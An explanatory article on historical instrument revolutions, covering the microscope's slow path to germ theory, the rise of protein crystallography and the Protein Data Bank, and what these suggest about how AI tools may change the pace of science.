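# Past instrument revolutions as precedents for faster science through AI tools

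## What counts as an instrument revolution, and how is its effect on science measured?

A scientific instrument, or research tool, is any device, technique, dataset or program that lets researchers observe, measure, make or compute something for a study. This includes microscopes and telescopes, but also shared databases of protein structures and statistical programs. An instrument revolution happens when a new or much cheaper instrument lets researchers study questions that nobody could study before, or makes a rare measurement routine. The microscope opened new questions by revealing bacteria, which nobody had seen until the seventeenth century. DNA sequencing, which reads the chemical letters in which cells store hereditary information, became routine as its price collapsed in the 2000s. X-ray crystallography (working out where the atoms in a crystal are from how it scatters X-rays) and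 computer simulation did both to some extent.

People went on doing the science through all of these changes. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Pushmeet Kohli (2026) places artificial intelligence in the same line as the telescope, the microscope and the computer, and insists that it remains "a tool in the hands of scientists". Kohli runs the science programme at the AI company Google DeepMind, so this is an insider's view. If it is right, the older instruments are some guide to how AI will affect the pace of research, though how good a guide depends partly on what one means by pace.

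### One study, task by task

Suppose an antibiotic has stopped working on a strain of bacteria in a hospital, and a microbiologist wants to know which mutation is responsible. The work might go like this, with invented but plausible durations:

1. Choose the question and read earlier work: two weeks.
2. Grow resistant and ordinary bacteria, and confirm that the drug kills only the ordinary ones: two weeks.
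3. Extract and read the DNA of both: three weeks.
4. Compare the two sequences and pick a likely mutation: one week.
5. Put that mutation into ordinary bacteria and see whether they become resistant: six weeks.
6. Interpret the result, write it up and answer the reviewers: sixteen weeks.

A research pipeline is a chain of steps like this one, from choosing a question to checking the finding and, in some cases, using it outside the laboratory. Its bottleneck is the step whose speed or reliability limits the whole pipeline. Here the bottleneck is probably writing and reviewing, which DNA sequencers don't improve.

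A better sequencer speeds up the study by taking over step 3, but the microbiologist still decides that this strain deserves attention, judges whether the mutation makes biological sense, and works out what to do if step 5 fails. Other instruments, such as the first microscopes, make a new task possible rather than taking over an existing one, but someone still has to choose to look and then interpret what they see.

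### Three yardsticks

"This tool sped up science" can mean that one measurement became cheaper or faster, that researchers made more findings or more important ones, or that something changed outside the laboratory, such as a cure reaching patients. People too easily move from the first meaning to the third.

Give the microbiologist a sequencer that is a thousand times faster. Step 3 shrinks from three weeks to half an hour, and the study as a whole from thirty weeks to twenty-seven. Now suppose the finding leads to a new antibiotic, after another twelve years of chemistry, animal tests and clinical trials. Patients get the drug three weeks earlier than they otherwise would, at the end of a wait of more than twelve years. A thousandfold gain on the first yardstick has become a gain of less than half a percent on the third. (Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a whole process speeds up when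 one part does, gives the general arithmetic.)

The gain on the second yardstick should be larger than this suggests, because researchers would use such a machine to do bigger studies, not merely to finish the same one three weeks sooner. If the cost fell along with the time, the microbiologist could read five hundred strains instead of two and find mutations that the smaller comparison would have missed. The third yardstick can also rise sharply, but only when the measurement is itself what the patient needs. For example, a doctor who can read the DNA of an infection within the hour may be able to pick a drug that still works. A new antibiotic takes more than a measurement, as do most of the cures that people hope for from biology.

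The measures also differ in how easy they are to use. Prices and speeds are easy to measure, but for findings, researchers usually count papers, patents and citations. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, who counted AI papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2019), call these measures imperfect. A deeper difficulty is that it is often impossible to say when a discovery happened, as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn pointed out in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Joseph Priestley collected oxygen in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide, then in 1775 for an unusually good sort of common air. Antoine Lavoisier recognised it as a distinct gas by 1777, but continued to believe things about it that chemists later rejected. Kuhn argues that any single date is arbitrary because discovering something new involves recognising both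 that it exists and what it is, and recognising what it is takes time. Counts of discoveries per decade are therefore imprecise too. Outcomes such as cures are easier to recognise, but they arrive late and have many causes besides the instrument.

Kohli's essay shows how easily different measures of scientific progress can be confused. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which arrangements of atoms form stable materials, produced 2.2 million candidates and rated 380,000 of them as stable enough to be potentially useful. Kohli equates the release of those 380,000 with eight hundred years of scientific progress, which converts a number of predictions into years. As Kohli also says, laboratories must still make and test the promising candidates, so the figure doesn't measure how many new materials are in actual batteries or solar panels.

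### Do tools or concepts drive science?

Historians have disagreed for decades about what holds a science back, and the answer determines whether we should expect a better instrument to bring more findings.

Kuhn's answer gives most weight to concepts. His term "paradigm" means an achievement that a scientific community takes as its model, and that determines which problems are worth solving and which methods count. "Normal science" is the work done inside a paradigm, and a scientific revolution replaces one paradigm with another. Kuhn also gives instruments a role, though many readers have thought he ignored them. He lists "law, theory, application, and instrumentation together" in his definition of a paradigm, and he grants that technology has often been vital to the birth of new sciences. But he denies that instruments do much without ideas to direct them.

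Kuhn's best evidence is that people with the right apparatus still missed discoveries. Priestley and Lavoisier both ran a standard test for the goodness of air, mixing the gas with nitric oxide and measuring what was left. The test was based on experience with ordinary air, and the reading came out close to that of ordinary air, so they reported that the gas was ordinary air. When Wilhelm Roentgen noticed a screen glowing across the room from his cathode-ray tube in 1895, laboratories all over Europe owned similar tubes. Other physicists must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it, and at least one had seen the glow but did not recognise its significance. Kuhn's other argument concerns data. Seventeenth-century naturalists compiled enormous "histories" of heat, colour and wind with little theory to guide them. The result, he says, was a morass in which facts that later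 proved important were mixed with observations such as the warmth of dung heaps. This is a challenge to the hope that cheap measurement will produce understanding by itself.

Tool-centred writers see skill in making and handling apparatus as a source of discovery in its own right, rather than a service to theorists who want a prediction checked. In 1983 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave a lecture called "Of Sealing Wax and String", after the materials of home-made apparatus. Its heroes, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *Derek J. de Solla Price*, were the unsung people "with brains in their fingertips" who often brought about major breakthroughs.

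Peter Galison, a historian of physics at Harvard, makes a subtler case in *Image and Logic* (1997), which treats theory and instruments as separate strands of physics, each with its own history. According to a review in Harvard Magazine, the book's central observation is that a break in one strand, such as the arrival of quantum mechanics among theorists, does not coincide with breaks in the others. Particle physicists who photographed collisions in cloud chambers and bubble chambers formed one continuing tradition, and those who counted events electronically formed another. If instrument-building continues unbroken through a revolution in theory, then theory cannot fully determine how instruments develop.

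Galison later applied the argument to Einstein, the least promising case for it. In his talk *Einstein and Poincaré*, he recalls that speakers at the 1979 Einstein centenary discussed physics only as theory. The conversation with him in the American Institute of Physics' *Einstein's Time* is mainly about whether anyone can really understand Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity without the technology that railways and cities were then using to synchronise clocks. The link is suggestive but proves less than it may seem to, since a great many engineers worked on synchronised clocks without proposing relativity.

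The physicist Freeman Dyson put the tool-centred view most bluntly, in a talk that Rickard excerpts. He counts seven revolutions driven by concepts over the past five hundred years (those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, plus quantum mechanics) and about twenty driven by tools. A concept-driven revolution explains old things in new ways, while a tool-driven one discovers new things that need explaining, as Galileo's telescope did, or the X-ray work behind the structure of DNA. The distinction is useful, but the tally is weak evidence, because Dyson names two of the twenty and declines to list the rest, and another judge could easily reach different totals. He is also unfair to Kuhn when he says Kuhn's theory rests on quantum mechanics alone, since Kuhn's book spends pages on oxygen, electricity and astronomy.

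Tools that moved from one science into another support Dyson better. Jogalekar (2010) gives the example of nuclear magnetic resonance in *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*. The physicist Isidor Rabi was sending beams of particles through magnetic fields when he noticed that they absorbed energy sharply at certain frequencies. Chemists and biologists later made this effect one of their main ways of determining the structure of molecules. Rabi's experiment was not prompted by a puzzle in biology, and biologists needed no new biological concept before the method became useful to them. X-ray crystallography also moved from physics into chemistry and biology.

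Kuhn's account of the discovery of Uranus has evidence for both sides of the dispute. Between 1690 and 1781 astronomers recorded the planet at least seventeen times and took it for a star. William Herschel then looked at it through a much better telescope, which he had built himself, and saw a disc, which a star would not have shown. This part of the account fits Price's view. But Herschel announced that he had found a comet, and another astronomer suggested a planet only months later, after attempts to fit a comet's orbit had failed. Once astronomers had accepted that there were planets left to find, they found twenty small ones in the next half-century with standard instruments. Kuhn thinks the changed expectation probably helped, though he calls the evidence equivocal.

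Dyson ended up near the middle, writing of Kuhn and Galison that "both pictures are true and neither is complete" (quoted in the blog post *Kuhn and Galison*, 2019). That view seems right as history, and the two pictures differ largely in emphasis, but the emphasis matters a good deal when predicting what a new tool will do. A cheaper instrument should bring discoveries quickly in a field short of observations, but may mostly add to the data nobody has interpreted in a field that already has more than it can handle. Which kind of field it is is a factual question, and economists have tried to test the tool-centred view statistically.

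### An invention of a method of inventing

Economists' interest in research tools came from the study of hybrid corn. In his doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Corn*, Zvi Griliches (1957) asked why American farmers took up hybrid seed at such different times in different states. He described hybrid corn as "an invention of a method of inventing". Breeders had acquired a procedure for producing superior plants, which they had to repeat for each region because nobody had bred one that would do well everywhere.

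A breeder first inbreeds corn by pollinating plants with their own pollen for four or more years and keeping only the best, which produces uniform but weak lines. Crossing two unrelated lines restores the vigour, and some of the offspring clearly outperform ordinary corn. The geneticist G.H. Shull proposed this method in 1908. It was commercially hopeless because the seed had to grow on one of the weak parents, which produced little seed, with kernels the wrong size for planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones found a solution, which was to cross two of the vigorous hybrids with each other and sell the seed of that "double cross".

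Pioneer, the first company devoted entirely to hybrid seed, did not produce a hybrid that lasted more than a few years on the market until 1931. Hybrids then spread quickly in Iowa, from 6 percent of the corn acreage in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, more than twenty-five years after the double cross was invented. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids raised yields by about 15 to 20 percent.

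To compare regions, Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of acreage, P, that farmers had planted with hybrids by year t:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, b sets how steeply it climbs, and a fixes where the curve sits in time. The curve separates a late start from a slow climb, two delays that are easy to confuse. Alabama started late mainly because nobody had yet bred a hybrid suited to it. Adoption there then climbed slowly, which Griliches attributed to farmers having less to gain from switching. A faster breeding method would have helped only with the late start. An instrument can be slow to show results for either reason.

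The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote of "the invention of the method of invention" in 1925, and Griliches later gave economists a worked case in corn. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, extended Griliches's approach to the new crop varieties that spread through developing countries. Cockburn and colleagues then applied it to AI and sorted research tools in a way that helps define an instrument revolution. Many tools only make an existing procedure cheaper or better. Others are methods of invention because they change how researchers find things. Some of these are useful in only one field, such as the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, which transformed parts of biomedicine but had no effect on aerospace. Optical lenses and digital computers changed research in many fields at once, and Cockburn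 and colleagues thought that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large datasets, might do the same.

Their leading example was Atomwise, a company whose specialised AI model, built for one scientific task, predicted which molecules would act on a biological target. They noted that no drug found this way had yet reached the market. The question has since widened to general AI systems, which can do many different research tasks, including planning and writing code. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, argue that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also looks like a method of invention, because it can help with observation, analysis, communication and the organisation of research. Their evidence consists of AI patents, the heavy use of chatbots by scientists and programmers,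 and the roughly sixty public companies a quarter that mention AI in connection with research when they talk to investors. These measure activity and adoption but provide little information about findings, and Baily and colleagues themselves call the evidence suggestive. They also caution that the gains from earlier machine learning may be fading, in which case generative AI would have to match them just to keep productivity growing at its recent rate, a concern that applies to any new instrument.

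## What did the microscope change, and why did medicine wait two centuries for it?

The first gains from the microscope seemed to fade. Between 1661 and 1683, a few people discovered capillaries, plant cells and bacteria. Yet nobody proved that a particular bacterium causes a particular disease until 1876, two hundred years after the first detailed description of bacteria.

### The early discoveries

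Instrument makers were building microscopes by the 1620s, but the first great discovery with one came in 1661, when the Italian anatomist Marcello Malpighi saw capillaries, the vessels that connect arteries to veins, in the lung of a frog. William Harvey had argued in 1628 that blood flows out through the arteries and back through the veins, but he could not show how it crossed from one to the other. Physiologists already knew what Harvey's theory left unexplained, so they understood at once what Malpighi's observation meant.

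No such theory existed for the next two discoveries. In *Micrographia* (1665) the English experimenter Robert Hooke drew the tiny boxes he saw in a slice of cork and called them cells. He was looking at the walls of dead plant tissue, and had no reason to think that all living things consist of cells. Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, found microbes, and *The unseen world* (Lane, 2015) traces his discovery through his letters to the Royal Society in London. In September 1674 Leeuwenhoek reported creatures in lake water that he judged a thousand times smaller than cheese mites. In October 1676 he described much smaller ones in water he had steeped pepper in. He compared them with grains of sand, and from his figures Lane estimates that they were under 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, which makes them bacteria.

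Hardly anyone else could see the little animals. The Society's secretary published only three of the twelve letters Leeuwenhoek sent after the one about the lake, and none that mentioned the animals. The physicist Christiaan Huygens suspected an illusion. Leeuwenhoek refused to explain his methods and instead sent signed statements from eight respectable witnesses. The botanist Nehemiah Grew tried to repeat the observations for the Society and failed. Hooke failed twice before he succeeded in 1677. He then showed the animals to the fellows and published his method.

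### How the two kinds of microscope work

Leeuwenhoek used a simple microscope, which is a single small lens held close to the eye. Its magnification is roughly

M = 250 mm / f

where f is the lens's focal length and 250 millimetres is a comfortable viewing distance for the naked eye. A glass bead with a focal length of one millimetre therefore magnifies about 250 times. The user has to peer through a pinhole at a specimen that almost touches the glass. Hooke knew that such lenses gave clearer images than his own instrument, but found them "offensive to my eye".

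He preferred the compound microscope, in which one lens (the objective) forms an enlarged image inside a tube and a second (the eyepiece) magnifies that image. An objective that enlarges twenty times and an eyepiece that enlarges ten times together magnify two hundred times. But the eyepiece also enlarges every fault in the objective's image, and two faults were serious. Glass bends blue light more than red, so the colours focus at different distances and details have coloured fringes (chromatic aberration). Light passing through the edge of a lens focuses nearer the glass than light passing through the middle, which blurs the image (spherical aberration).

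Makers could reduce both faults by blocking the edge of the lens, but this dimmed the image, lost fine detail and turned small bright points into discs. *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology* (Bracegirdle, 1977) describes how this affected the study of tissues. In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that all the tissues he had examined consisted of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across, but his lenses had produced the globules. Xavier Bichat, whose work around 1800 made tissues the basis of pathology, had distrusted the microscope so much that he never used it, and relied on dissection and chemical tests.

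### Did microscopy stagnate in the eighteenth century?

Historians used to say that microscopy declined as its pioneers died, the lenses didn't improve, and the microscope became a toy for wealthy amateurs. Some date the decline to between 1690 and 1710.

Ratcliff (2009), in *The quest for the invisible*, argues that this is wrong. He searched library catalogues and a hundred periodicals of the time and compiled 2,900 titles, including many papers that historians had never discussed. He attributes the apparent decline to scholars raising their standards. Only one person can look through a microscope at a time, and because individual craftsmen made the instruments, no two were alike. Many seventeenth-century observations of the smallest creatures had proved impossible to repeat. Scholars after 1700 therefore turned to things that were small but not invisible, such as insects and seeds, so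 that colleagues with ordinary microscopes could check their reports.

From the 1740s, naturalists returned to studying smaller organisms. Abraham Trembley found that a freshwater polyp cut into pieces would grow into several whole polyps, and he sent living specimens to colleagues so they could see for themselves. The Danish naturalist Otto Friedrich Müller later sorted microscopic animals into species, an advance on Carl Linnaeus, the founder of modern classification, who had put them all into a genus called *Chaos*. Ratcliff thinks that such work made the nineteenth-century research possible, and that the story of stagnation began with early users of improved microscopes, who celebrated the seventeenth-century pioneers and forgot everyone in between.

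A long list of titles shows that people were active, which is weaker evidence than Trembley's and Müller's results, but together they make it hard to claim that scientific microscopy stopped. However, Ratcliff deliberately leaves out the part closest to medicine, microscopic anatomy, which studies the fine structure of larger bodies. Bichat's distrust and Milne-Edwards's globules suggest that this field was still weak in the 1820s. Naturalists could make progress with the microscopes they had, while doctors gained very little from them.

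### Better lenses and a theory of cells

Opticians had removed colour fringes from telescopes by 1760. They used achromatic lenses, which join a convex lens of crown glass to a concave lens of flint glass that spreads the colours the opposite way. Microscope objectives are harder to grind because they are much smaller, and removing the fringes did not remove the blur. In 1824 the physicist Augustin Fresnel found that the newest achromatic microscopes were no better than the old ones at magnifications above 200.

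Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant who worked on lenses in his spare time, discovered how to combine lenses without blurring the image. In *On Some Properties in Achromatic Object-Glasses*, Lister (1830) describes borrowing a set of five achromatic lenses from Munich that could screw together in many combinations. Most combinations gave a blurred image, but one set of three and one set of four gave a very sharp one, and he worked out why. An achromatic lens of this kind has two points on its axis from which light passes through almost without spherical aberration. A maker can put the specimen at one of these points, then place a second achromatic lens so that the light reaches it as if from one of its own two points. Together the lenses magnify strongly and keep the image sharp. This gave makers a rule for stacking lenses, which they had previously done by trial and error.

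Lister improved the microscope's optics, which quickly affected the study of tissues. In 1827 he and the physician Thomas Hodgkin used one of his improved microscopes and reported that muscle consists of fibres rather than globules. According to Bracegirdle, by 1840 anyone who wanted a microscope fit for serious work could easily buy one.

By then the German scientists Matthias Schleiden (1838) and Theodor Schwann (1839) had proposed that all plants and animals consist of cells. This gave microscopists a theory of what they were looking at, some 170 years after Hooke saw cells in cork. In the 1850s the pathologist Rudolf Virchow extended cell theory to disease by tracing tumours and other disorders to changes in the body's own cells, but the theory did little to explain infection.

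### From seeing bacteria to proving what they do

The idea that microbes cause disease was not new. *From Observing Little Animalcules to Detecting Fastidious Bacteria* recounts that the Austrian physician Marc von Plenciz blamed contagious diseases on the microscopic animals Leeuwenhoek had seen, about forty years after Leeuwenhoek's death. In 1835 Agostino Bassi showed by experiment that a microscopic fungus was killing silkworms. The anatomist Jakob Henle, who later taught Robert Koch, argued in 1840 that living agents cause contagion. In the 1860s Louis Pasteur gave the theory much firmer support by showing that microbes cause fermentation and decay, and that they come from other microbes rather than from dead matter.

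Even so, a good microscope could not settle whether bacteria caused disease, because supporters and opponents of germ theory would have seen the same thing through it. When London's pathologists debated the theory in April 1875, the speakers accepted that bacteria were present in contagious disease, according to *Selections and Abstracts* (1901). But a Dr Bastian argued that the diseased body produced the bacteria.

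Koch, then a country doctor, began in 1876 with anthrax, whose bacteria are large. His *Zur Untersuchung von pathogenen Organismen* (1881) explains that many other bacteria are so small and plain that nobody could tell them from tissue debris without staining them. Microscopists had stained tissues with carmine, a red dye, since the 1850s, and the new synthetic aniline dyes worked well on bacteria. But the dyes also reacted with the protein in blood and pus to form coloured grains that looked like bacteria. To prevent this, Koch dried a thin film of the sample on glass and heated it to 120–130°C for a few minutes, which made the protein insoluble. Much longer heating stopped the bacteria from taking up the dye. This way of preparing samples eliminated false grains, just as Lister's lenses had eliminated false globules.

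Optics improved again in the same decade. Ernst Abbe, a physicist working with the microscope maker Carl Zeiss in Jena, showed in 1873 that light itself limits what a microscope can separate, however perfect the glass:

d = λ / (2n sin θ)

Here d is the smallest distance at which two points still appear separate, λ is the wavelength of the light, n measures how strongly the material between specimen and lens bends light, and θ is half the angle of the cone of light entering the lens. Blocking the edge of a lens makes θ smaller and d larger, which is why the old cure for blur lost detail. With green light (0.55 micrometres) and air in the gap, an excellent lens can separate points about 0.3 micrometres apart. A drop of oil in the gap raises n from 1 to about 1.5 and reduces d to about 0.2 micrometres. Zeiss began selling oil-immersion lenses in 1878. Abbe also designed a condenser that lit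 the specimen with a wide cone of light, which made the outlines of clear tissue fade and the stained bacteria stand out.

Koch then turned to tuberculosis, which by his figures killed one person in seven. Existing methods had shown nothing, so he had to find a new stain. His 1882 paper, *The etiology of tuberculosis*, describes leaving the specimen in an alkaline solution of blue dye for about a day, then treating it briefly with a brown dye. The brown replaced the blue in the diseased tissue, but thin rods within it stayed blue. Of the other bacteria he tried, only that of leprosy also kept the blue.

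Koch then wrote that finding the rods in every case of tuberculosis did not prove that they caused it. To prove that they did, he had to separate them from everything else in the body. He used a solid surface, where each kind of microbe grows in its own patch, because liquid cultures easily become mixtures. He set blood serum into a clear jelly, smeared specks of diseased lung on it and kept it at body temperature. Colonies became visible to the naked eye only in the second week. The microbiologist Thomas Brock, commenting on the paper, points out that Koch would have failed if he had thrown the cultures away after the first week.

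After growing the bacteria through several transfers, Koch injected them into healthy animals. The animals developed tuberculosis, while untreated controls kept in the same conditions stayed healthy. His work provided a way to grow bacteria on solid media and a set of rules for proving that a microbe causes a disease, by isolating it, growing it and infecting healthy animals with it. Textbooks now call these rules Koch's postulates. Koch noted that only anthrax had previously met this standard. For gonorrhoea, leprosy and several other human diseases, doctors knew only that microbes were present.

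Medicine benefited from this much sooner in some areas than in others. Joseph Lister, the lens-maker's son, began using antiseptics in surgery in 1865 based on Pasteur's work, before anyone had proved that a microbe caused any human disease. Koch's colleagues had an antitoxin for diphtheria in the 1890s. For tuberculosis, Koch could recommend disinfecting what patients coughed up, but the first effective drug, streptomycin, came only in the 1940s.

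### What caused the delay?

In *Bad Medicine* (2006), the historian David Wootton puts much of the blame for the delay on doctors. According to the historian of science Steven Shapin, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, Wootton thinks germ theory should have been a short step from the first microscopes. He finds something close to it in a book of 1647, and says physicians ignored the evidence out of loyalty to older theories. Shapin objects to historians praising and blaming people in the past by present standards. McManus's objection, in *Hippocratic oafs, curers of ill repute* (2006), is more practical. He would like to see Wootton find bacteria in rotting meat with a microscope like Leeuwenhoek's.

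Poor lenses can't fully explain the delay either. In the 1980s Brian Ford photographed specimens through one of Leeuwenhoek's surviving microscopes and recorded details smaller than a micrometre, as Lane reports. The lens was good enough to show bacteria in pond water, at least when an expert used it. But Leeuwenhoek didn't train successors, and most microscopists chose the compound microscope, which was more comfortable to use but gave worse images until about 1830.

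Wootton's case is stronger for the nineteenth century. Filippo Pacini described the cholera bacterium in 1854, thirty years before Koch, and few doctors took notice. Bassi's silkworm experiments show what a patient investigator could already prove in the 1830s. If doctors had been more interested, the proof that a bacterium causes anthrax might have come a few decades sooner.

It is much less plausible that anyone could have proved germ theory in 1700. Even a doctor who already believed it would have had no dye that picked out the tubercle bacillus and no accepted way to tell a cause of disease from a by-product. But some of what was missing was not technically difficult. People had jelly, blood serum and guinea pigs long before Koch, but no reason to combine them as he did. The delay therefore probably had several successive causes, and better lenses alone would have removed only one of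 them. By the time of the 1875 debate, good microscopes had been easy to buy for thirty-five years.

### The same pattern in later microscopes

The electron microscope went through a similar sequence much faster. Ernst Ruska built one in 1933 that showed finer detail than any light microscope, because electrons have a far shorter wavelength than light. But the beam destroys living material and cannot pass through thick tissue. During the 1940s and early 1950s, biologists learned to preserve cells chemically, embed them in plastic and cut slices less than a tenth of a micrometre thick. After that, pictures of the inside of cells became routine. Jacques Dubochet later found a way to cool water so fast that it solidified without forming crystals, which eventually let researchers image single proteins.

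Super-resolution microscopes get past Abbe's limit with visible light. The Nobel Prize's *Revealing secrets on a tiny scale* describes one version, in which researchers attach fluorescent molecules to the parts of a cell they want to see and make only a few glow at a time. A computer locates the centre of each isolated spot far more precisely than the width of its blur, then combines thousands of such images into a sharp picture. Here the preparation had to come first, because the method needs molecules that switch on and off. Eric Betzig and colleagues demonstrated it on cells in 2006, and manufacturers were selling super-resolution microscopes within a few years.

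## How did X-ray crystallography become a routine tool of biology?

Most molecules in a cell are smaller than Abbe's limit for a light microscope, and their atoms are far smaller still, since the wavelength of visible light is about five thousand times the width of an atom. X-rays have wavelengths of around 0.1 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), short enough to resolve atoms. But nobody has the materials to build an effective X-ray microscope, as Curry points out in *Structural Biology* (2015). Crystallographers instead record how a crystal scatters X-rays, then calculate the picture that a lens would have formed. It took 46 years to do this for a protein, and about forty more to make it routine.

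### From spots to spacings

A single molecule scatters X-rays too weakly to be of much use. A crystal contains an enormous number of copies of the molecule lined up the same way, so the waves they scatter reinforce one another in certain directions and make bright spots on film.

Picture the crystal as a stack of flat layers of atoms, each a distance d from the next. X-rays arrive at an angle θ to the layers, and a little of the beam reflects off each one. A wave that reflects off the second layer travels further than a wave that reflects off the first, by a distance of 2d sin θ. If this is a whole number of wavelengths, the waves from all the layers rise and fall together. At other angles they cancel. Bright spots therefore appear only where

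nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength and n is a whole number. This is Bragg's law. For example, a common type of laboratory X-ray tube gives a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, and with it table salt produces a strong reflection at 15.8°. The sine of 15.8° is 0.272, so with n = 1

d = 0.154 / (2 × 0.272) = 0.283 nanometres

which is the distance between neighbouring layers of atoms in salt. Smaller spacings give larger angles, so the spots furthest from the centre of the film carry the finest detail.

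### The phase problem

Spacings alone don't show where the atoms are. For that, crystallographers also use the brightness of the spots. Electrons do the scattering, and each spot corresponds to a regular ripple in the density of electrons through the crystal. Adding up the ripples rebuilds the structure. Along one direction the sum is

ρ(x) = A₀ + A₁ cos(2πx − φ₁) + A₂ cos(4πx − φ₂) + …

where ρ is the density of electrons and x runs from 0 to 1 across the unit that repeats throughout the crystal. Each A is the height of a ripple, and each φ, its phase, sets where the crests fall. The intensity of a spot is proportional to A², so measuring the spot gives A. But film and electronic detectors record only intensity, and the phases are lost. Without them nobody can do the sum, since a ripple with the wrong phase can put a dip where there should be an atom. Crystallographers call this the phase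 problem, and for proteins it was the bottleneck for decades.

### From salt to haemoglobin

X-ray crystallography began in 1912 as a test of whether X-rays were waves. Max von Laue's co-workers in Munich fired X-rays at a crystal of copper sulphate and saw a regular pattern of spots. By the end of the year Lawrence Bragg had realised that such a pattern could show where the atoms were. He and his father William soon solved the structures of salt and diamond. A simple crystal allows few arrangements of atoms, so they could get around the phase problem by guessing one, calculating the spots it would give and comparing these with the film.

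Guessing gets much harder as molecules grow. Penicillin has only 23 atoms apart from hydrogen, yet Dorothy Hodgkin and her colleagues in Oxford worked on it for several years before they had the structure in 1945. The structure settled a dispute among chemists by showing an unusual ring of four atoms. By then, doctors were already curing infections with penicillin, and manufacturers were growing the mould in tanks.

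In the 1950s Herbert Hauptman and Jerome Karle showed how to calculate likely phases for small molecules from the intensities alone. They used the fact that electron density can't be negative and gathers in separate peaks around atoms, which rules out most combinations of phases. These "direct methods" work for molecules of up to about a thousand atoms, and they made solving small structures routine once computers could do the arithmetic. By 2019 chemists had deposited more than a million such structures in a shared database.

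Proteins are long chains of amino acids, folded into shapes that largely determine what they do. Most are too big for direct methods, and they are hard to crystallise. In 1934 J.D. Bernal and Hodgkin (then Dorothy Crowfoot) obtained the first clear pattern from a protein, the digestive enzyme pepsin, by sealing the crystals in glass tubes so that they stayed wet. Spots at large angles showed that the molecule had a definite structure, at a time when many chemists thought of proteins as loose clumps. But nobody could work out the structure from the pattern.

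James Watson and Francis Crick were the first to work out the structure of DNA, in 1953, by avoiding the phase problem. They built a model from chemical knowledge and sparse X-ray data from King's College London, and Curry calls the model "a highly educated guess". The approach worked because the double helix is simple and symmetrical. The model immediately suggested how cells copy their genes.

No such guess was possible for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Max Perutz started on it in 1937 and found a way to the phases in 1953. He attached mercury atoms at the same places in every molecule, without disturbing the rest of the crystal, and measured how the spots changed. If P and φ are the height and phase of a ripple from the protein alone, and H and ψ are those from the mercury, the new intensity is proportional to

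P² + H² + 2PH cos(φ − ψ)

Finding a few heavy atoms is about as hard as solving a small molecule, and it gives H and ψ. Measurements with and without mercury give everything else except φ. Two angles have the same cosine, so this leaves two possible phases, and a second kind of heavy atom decides between them. Perutz had worked for sixteen years without a usable way to find the phases. His Cambridge colleague John Kendrew used the method to solve myoglobin, a smaller relative of haemoglobin, in 1958, and Perutz solved haemoglobin in 1960.

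### The bottleneck moves

After that, measuring the spots took up much of the time. Laboratory X-ray tubes are weak, so exposures were long, and each structure needed many of them. In the 1970s crystallographers began to use synchrotrons, large rings in which electrons travel at almost the speed of light and give off intense X-rays. In *50th anniversary of the Stanford SSRL synchrotron radiation and protein crystallography initiative* (Helliwell, Nave and Szebenyi, 2026), one author recalls that exposures that had taken 24 to 36 hours took only a few minutes at Cornell University's synchrotron, which opened to protein crystallographers in 1981.

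This several-hundredfold gain created a new problem, because the intense beam destroyed the crystals. Researchers solved it by cooling the crystals to the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Haas was the first to do this successfully, in 1967, but the technique became universal only in the 1990s, according to *The early history of cryo-cooling for macromolecular crystallography* (Haas, 2020). Few people had needed cooling before synchrotrons, and convenient ways of mounting a cold crystal appeared only around 1990.

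Other steps became easier at about the same time. Early protein crystallographers were limited to proteins plentiful in nature, such as haemoglobin from blood or myoglobin from whale muscle. Genetic engineering let later researchers produce almost any protein in bacteria, at least in principle. It also made phases easier to determine, because bacteria fed a selenium compound build selenium into the protein, and selenium scatters X-rays differently as the wavelength changes. A crystallographer at a synchrotron could therefore measure one crystal at several wavelengths instead of preparing several crystals with different heavy atoms. Electronic detectors replaced film, and programs began to do much of the work of fitting atoms into the electron density.

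By the late 1990s, researchers had solved several protein structures within a day of collecting the X-ray data, according to *Automated MAD and MIR structure solution* (Terwilliger and Berendzen, 1999). Whole projects sped up much less. In the early 1990s, Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues worked for more than two years on GroEL, a large protein that helps others to fold. Science (2008) reports his estimate that a protein of similar difficulty would by then take about two months. That was the pace of a specialised centre, and in ordinary laboratories a difficult human protein still took one to three years from gene to structure in 2004.

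Most of that time went into making enough pure protein and getting it to crystallise. Nobody can reliably predict which mixture of salts and acidity will make a given protein form crystals, so researchers try hundreds. Robots do this faster and with smaller drops, but some proteins don't crystallise in any of the mixtures tried. According to *On the state of crystallography*, data collection at a standard synchrotron generally took a few seconds by 2017, so speeding it up further would have saved almost no time on a typical project.

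### The Protein Data Bank

In 1971 crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the positions of atoms in proteins and other large biological molecules. They expected many more structures, as *The PDB and the ribosome* recalls, because more laboratories were joining the field and each structure was taking less labour. The archive opened with seven. The yearly totals come from RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*, published by its American branch, and the latest from its Japanese branch, PDBj (2026):

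| Date | Structures in the archive |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 13 |
| 1990 | 507 |
| 2000 | 13,583 |
| 2010 | 69,486 |
| 2020 | 172,815 |
| 11 November 2026 | 262,786 |

The archive grew almost twenty-sevenfold in the 1990s, when synchrotrons, cooling, genetic engineering and the selenium method all came into wide use, and about fivefold in the next decade. No single invention accounts for the 1990s jump, and several of these techniques had existed for years before it.

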